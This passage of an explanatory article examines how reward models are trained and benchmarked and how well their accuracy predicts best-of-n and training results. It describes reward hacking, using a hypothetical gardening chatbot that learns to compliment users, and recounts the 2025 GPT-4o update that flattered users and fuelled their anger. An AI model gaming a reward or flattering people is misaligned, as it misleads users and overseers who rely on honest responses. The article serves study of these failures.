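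Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, define for one pair as

loss = log(1 + e^(score of rejected response − score of chosen response))

If the chosen response scores 1.0 and the rejected one 0.2, the loss is 0.37. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.17. The log loss is the average of these losses over all pairs, here using natural logarithms.

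Generative reward models, a newer kind, write out an assessment of both responses and then name the better one.

| | Engagement classifier | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Readers going about their own business | Paid annotators, volunteers or another AI model |
| What they are asked | Usually nothing: they click, vote or scroll | Which response is better, often with written guidelines |
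| How pairs arise | An analyst matches existing texts, or a site tests several versions | A developer samples several responses to one prompt |
| Likely confounds | Author, timing, exposure, earlier votes | Which AI model wrote the response, and the length and formatting typical of that model |
| What the score is for | Forecasting, or choosing among texts that people wrote | Choosing what an AI system shows users, or training it |

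Some data fall between the two columns. Visitors to LMArena compare responses voluntarily, and ChatGPT users can give a response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down without anyone asking them to compare it with another.

### Selecting for a high score

Analysts usually test an engagement classifier on texts like those it learned from. But a reward model is used to train a system to produce high-scoring texts, which may be rare among the reward model's own training pairs. So an unintended feature can come to dominate the system's output even if relying on it barely lowered the reward model's accuracy.

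Best-of-n selection is the simplest example. The system writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Suppose 5% of a gardening chatbot's answers compliment the user's garden. People don't care about the compliments, but the reward model scores every answer with a compliment above every answer without one. In all other pairs, it picks the better answer 75% of the time.

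Exactly one answer contains a compliment in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of random pairs. The reward model predicts the human choice correctly in half of those pairs, because people are equally likely to prefer either answer. Its pair accuracy is therefore 0.905 × 75% + 0.095 × 50% = 72.6%, only 2.4 percentage points lower than it would be without the flaw.

When the chatbot writes n answers, the one it shows contains a compliment whenever at least one of the n does. The probability of that is 1 − 0.95^n:

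| Answers written (n) | Answers shown that contain a compliment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 16 | 56% |
| 64 | 96% |

With 16 answers, there is a 37% chance that exactly one contains a compliment. The user then gets that answer, even if it is worse than the other 15.

Training on the scores can have a similar effect. The language model responds to many prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the goal as maximising

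average score − λ × KL divergence from the original model

The second term penalizes the model for moving away from how it wrote before this training, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The best trade-off multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a compliment adds 1 point to an answer's score, and answers with compliments otherwise score the same as the rest. If λ is 0.5, the share of answers with a compliment rises from 5% to 28%. If λ is 0.2, it rises to 89%.

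The held-out pairs no longer resemble what the system writes, because compliments are still rare in them. Accuracy on those pairs is therefore a poor guide to how well the reward model ranks the new answers. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when training keeps raising the score while the responses get worse.

### Current benchmarks

Several public benchmarks measure the accuracy of reward models. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must give the one correct response a higher score than three incorrect ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best model in Malik and colleagues' table, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at recognising responses that stayed on topic, but 66.3% at recognising those that followed a precise instruction such as "Answer without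 the letter u".

The format has a large effect on the score. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 79.5% on the original RewardBench 2, where the right response has to beat three others at once. It got 90.1% in *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which made the test easier by splitting each set of four responses into three pairs, and also left out one of the six areas.

Lai and colleagues also tested models on two sets of human preferences, HelpSteer3 and PPE-Preference. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested whether reward models can pick the response that meets a particular user's needs. These are the highest scores in each study:

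| Benchmark | Guessing | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, four responses | 25% | 84.1% | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B |
| RewardBench 2, pairs | 50% | 93.4% | GPT-5 (chat version) |
| HelpSteer3 | 50% | 79.9% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning |
| PPE-Preference | 50% | 69.8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Personalized RewardBench | 50% | 72.4% to 75.9%, depending on the topic | Gemini 3 Flash |

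More capable general-purpose models have come out since these tests, but their accuracy at predicting human preferences may stay well below 100% because people disagree with one another.

Benchmark designers have several ways to keep length and style from deciding the result. In RewardBench 2, correctness determines most of the labels, and a program checks whether a response followed a precise instruction. A reward model therefore gains nothing by favouring long responses unless the correct ones happen to be longer. The benchmark also has questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score "red" and "green" about the same, and both well above any wrong answer.

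Another approach is to change the style and see how the reward model reacts. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested 26 reward models this way on pairs from the benchmark RM-Bench. They made ten kinds of change to the prompts or responses and used the Bradley-Terry probability to measure whether each model became less confident in the better response. On everyday chat, making the responses longer significantly reduced confidence in only 4 models, and adding formatting did so in 9. Replacing words with synonyms affected 20 models, and translating the responses affected 22. The model with the top score on RewardBench 2 lost confidence under six of the ten changes, so a high score on fixed pairs doesn't guarantee stable judgments.

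Ma and colleagues tried to make the two responses in each pair equal in general quality. They had the same AI model write both, one to meet the user's criteria and the other to avoid them. Human raters still gave the preferred responses about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others about 4.4. That gap may help explain why reward models with no information about the user did much better than guessing.

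### Accuracy and best-of-n selection

A benchmark is useful to a developer if reward models that score well on it also produce better systems. The evidence that they do is fairly good for best-of-n selection. Malik and colleagues had one language model write 16 responses to each prompt in seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. They had each of 113 reward models choose a response to each prompt, and graded the choices. Across the reward models, the average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average grade of the chosen responses. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports the same tendency for mathematics and code.

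This makes sense because best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, which is also what accuracy measures. Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Accuracy is a less reliable guide for imperfect models because, as the gardening example shows, two of them can have nearly the same accuracy and choose very different answers.

Ma and colleagues found a much weaker link. Scores on their benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the results of best-of-16 selection and 0.37 with the results of training. They call this a strong correlation, and it is higher than the 0.03 to 0.14 they found for an older personalised benchmark. But they compared only six reward models, and with so few, a benchmark with no predictive value would still produce a rank correlation of at least 0.37 about one time in four. Their confidence intervals put each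 model's accuracy within about 3 points, but that precision doesn't make up for the small number of models. The comparison with the older benchmark also favoured theirs, because they graded the final responses by the same users' criteria that they had used to build its pairs.

### Accuracy and training

The evidence is less encouraging for training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train copies of one language model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. Reward models that scored low on RewardBench 2 tended to give worse results, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 all raised the average to around 60.

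This held only when the reward model suited the language model. Results were much worse when the two had different starting points, even if the reward model was one of the most accurate. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying the method behind a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. An earlier paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training.

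#### Choosing correctly for the wrong reasons

Lai and colleagues suspected that some reward models make the right choices for reasons that cause problems in training. In their example, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. The better response is sympathetic and also has bullet points. If a generative reward model picks it "because of the bullet points", the choice counts as correct, but a system trained with that model may learn to write lists instead of showing sympathy.

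Two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, differed in accuracy by less than 1 point on each of three benchmarks. A language model improved when trained with Qwen3-14B, but a copy of the same model got much worse when trained with RRM-32B. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each pair of texts and judged whether the reward models' explanations matched it. On HelpSteer3, the explanations didn't match for 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

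Lai and colleagues then calculated a stricter score, the share of pairs where both the choice and the reason were right. The table shows how each measure correlated with the average performance of the trained language models. The last two rows leave out RRM-32B and are based on the published averages for the other six reward models.

| | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
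| Accuracy, all seven reward models | 0.366 | 0.382 | 0.220 |
| Accuracy with matching reasons, all seven | 0.947 | 0.924 | 0.963 |
| Accuracy, without RRM-32B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy with matching reasons, without RRM-32B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

Much of the gap between 0.366 and 0.947 comes from one reward model. Without it, the stricter score still predicts better on every benchmark, but with six models the differences could easily be luck.

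The measure has other weaknesses. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged the matches, and its own explanations scored highest. Lai and colleagues compared 53 of its match judgments with people's and found good agreement (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect). But a model's written reason, like a person's, may not be what determined its choice.

A more direct result supports their view. They trained new reward models that earned credit only for a correct choice with a matching reason. Language models trained with these averaged 59.7 and 61.7 for the smaller and larger versions, compared with 57.6 and 59.4 for those trained with reward models that earned credit for the choice alone.

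#### How far apart the scores are

Razin and colleagues give another reason why accuracy can fail to predict training results. Suppose a chatbot nearly always gives one of three answers, and the reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, in the correct order. The reward model also gives −1 to gibberish, which the chatbot never writes. The reward model's accuracy is perfect, but the scores for the chatbot's usual answers are too close together for the chatbot to learn much from them.

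*Reward variance* is the variance of the scores a reward model gives to responses the language model is likely to write. The time the language model needs to improve by a given amount provably grows at least in proportion to (reward variance)^(−1/3), so training can be extremely slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model if its reward variance is low.

To test this, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model using six reward models. Five had been trained on different mixtures of the language model's own responses and other models' responses. They built the sixth to rank every pair correctly but with scores close together. Throughout, they used a separate reward model in place of human preferences.

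| Share of prompts with the language model's own responses in the reward model's training | Reward variance | Accuracy on its own responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Built to be perfectly accurate | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

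After one pass through the training prompts, the improvement in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, at −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own responses, and at −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses.

The negative figures don't mean that accuracy is harmful. The sixth reward model is artificial, and it strongly influences a correlation among only six points. Reward variance and accuracy on the language model's own responses rank the other five identically, so the experiment can't show which matters more. It does suggest that developers should measure accuracy on responses from the system they plan to train, since accuracy on other models' responses ranked the five almost in reverse.

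High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own scores the most, but true quality didn't rise to match because the model was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed between language models, which fits Malik and colleagues' finding about mismatched models.

#### Errors that help

Some mistakes by a reward model can even speed up training, as Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show. In the simplest version of their theory, training changes a response's log-probability, before rescaling, at a rate of

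probability of the response × (its score − the average score)

Suppose a chatbot gives an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and a bad one 69% of the time, and an accurate reward model scores them 1, 0.8 and −1. The average score is −0.44. Training reinforces each answer at a rate equal to its probability times the difference between its score and the average. That is 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the excellent answer and 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37 for the mediocre one, about 26 times as fast. The chatbot therefore learns to give the mediocre answer nearly every time, and may take very long to move on from it. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1, only the excellent answer is above average, so only that answer is reinforced.

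Other errors make no difference, such as a wrong score for a response the system almost never writes. Shang and colleagues adjusted the accuracy measure to reflect this. Their version doesn't count a mistake if the rejected responses all score below the average for the language model's own responses, because training is unlikely to make them more common.

They tested both measures by training four language models with each of 13 reward models. The adjusted measure usually predicted the language models' improvement better, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The trends were similar when they calculated accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts.

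This need not conflict with the correlation of 0.87 that Malik and colleagues found, because that figure was for best-of-n selection. In their training results, reward models above a modest level differed little, which would also produce a weak correlation. The seven reward models that Lai and colleagues compared also had similar accuracies, between 73% and 76% on HelpSteer3, so the differences in accuracy could predict little, while the 113 in the best-of-n study covered a wide range.

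#### Robustness to changes of style

Zang and colleagues report one of the strongest correlations, −0.881, but for a narrower question. They took five reward models whose confidence held up well when prompts and responses were altered, and five whose confidence did not. With each, they trained one language model on ordinary prompts and responses and another on altered ones. GPT-5 then compared the two. The language model trained on altered text lost more often when the reward model had been more sensitive to the alterations.

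Each comparison was between two language models trained with the same reward model. A reward model that worked equally badly for both would look robust, so the result doesn't show which reward model produces the best system. Choosing five models from each end of the scale also tends to produce a higher correlation than choosing ten at random.

### When user ratings entered the reward

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April to limit the harm and began restoring the previous version the next day.

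OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the responses. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed the use of memory and newer data. OpenAI states these facts about its training without qualification.

OpenAI was more cautious about the cause in its later explanation. Its "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that in combination they may have contributed to sycophancy. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable responses, so OpenAI thought they "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, stated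 more definitely that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Neither account compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs data, so they don't show how much of the change came from the ratings. They also give no accuracy figures for a reward model.

The accounts are clearer about why OpenAI released the update. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. That trial measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had gone into the reward. If users' ratings favour agreeable responses, a model that has learned to be agreeable will do well in such a trial. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the positive user results.

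OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before releases and will block a release over a problem with a model's behaviour even when user trials look good. It also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it collects and uses their feedback.
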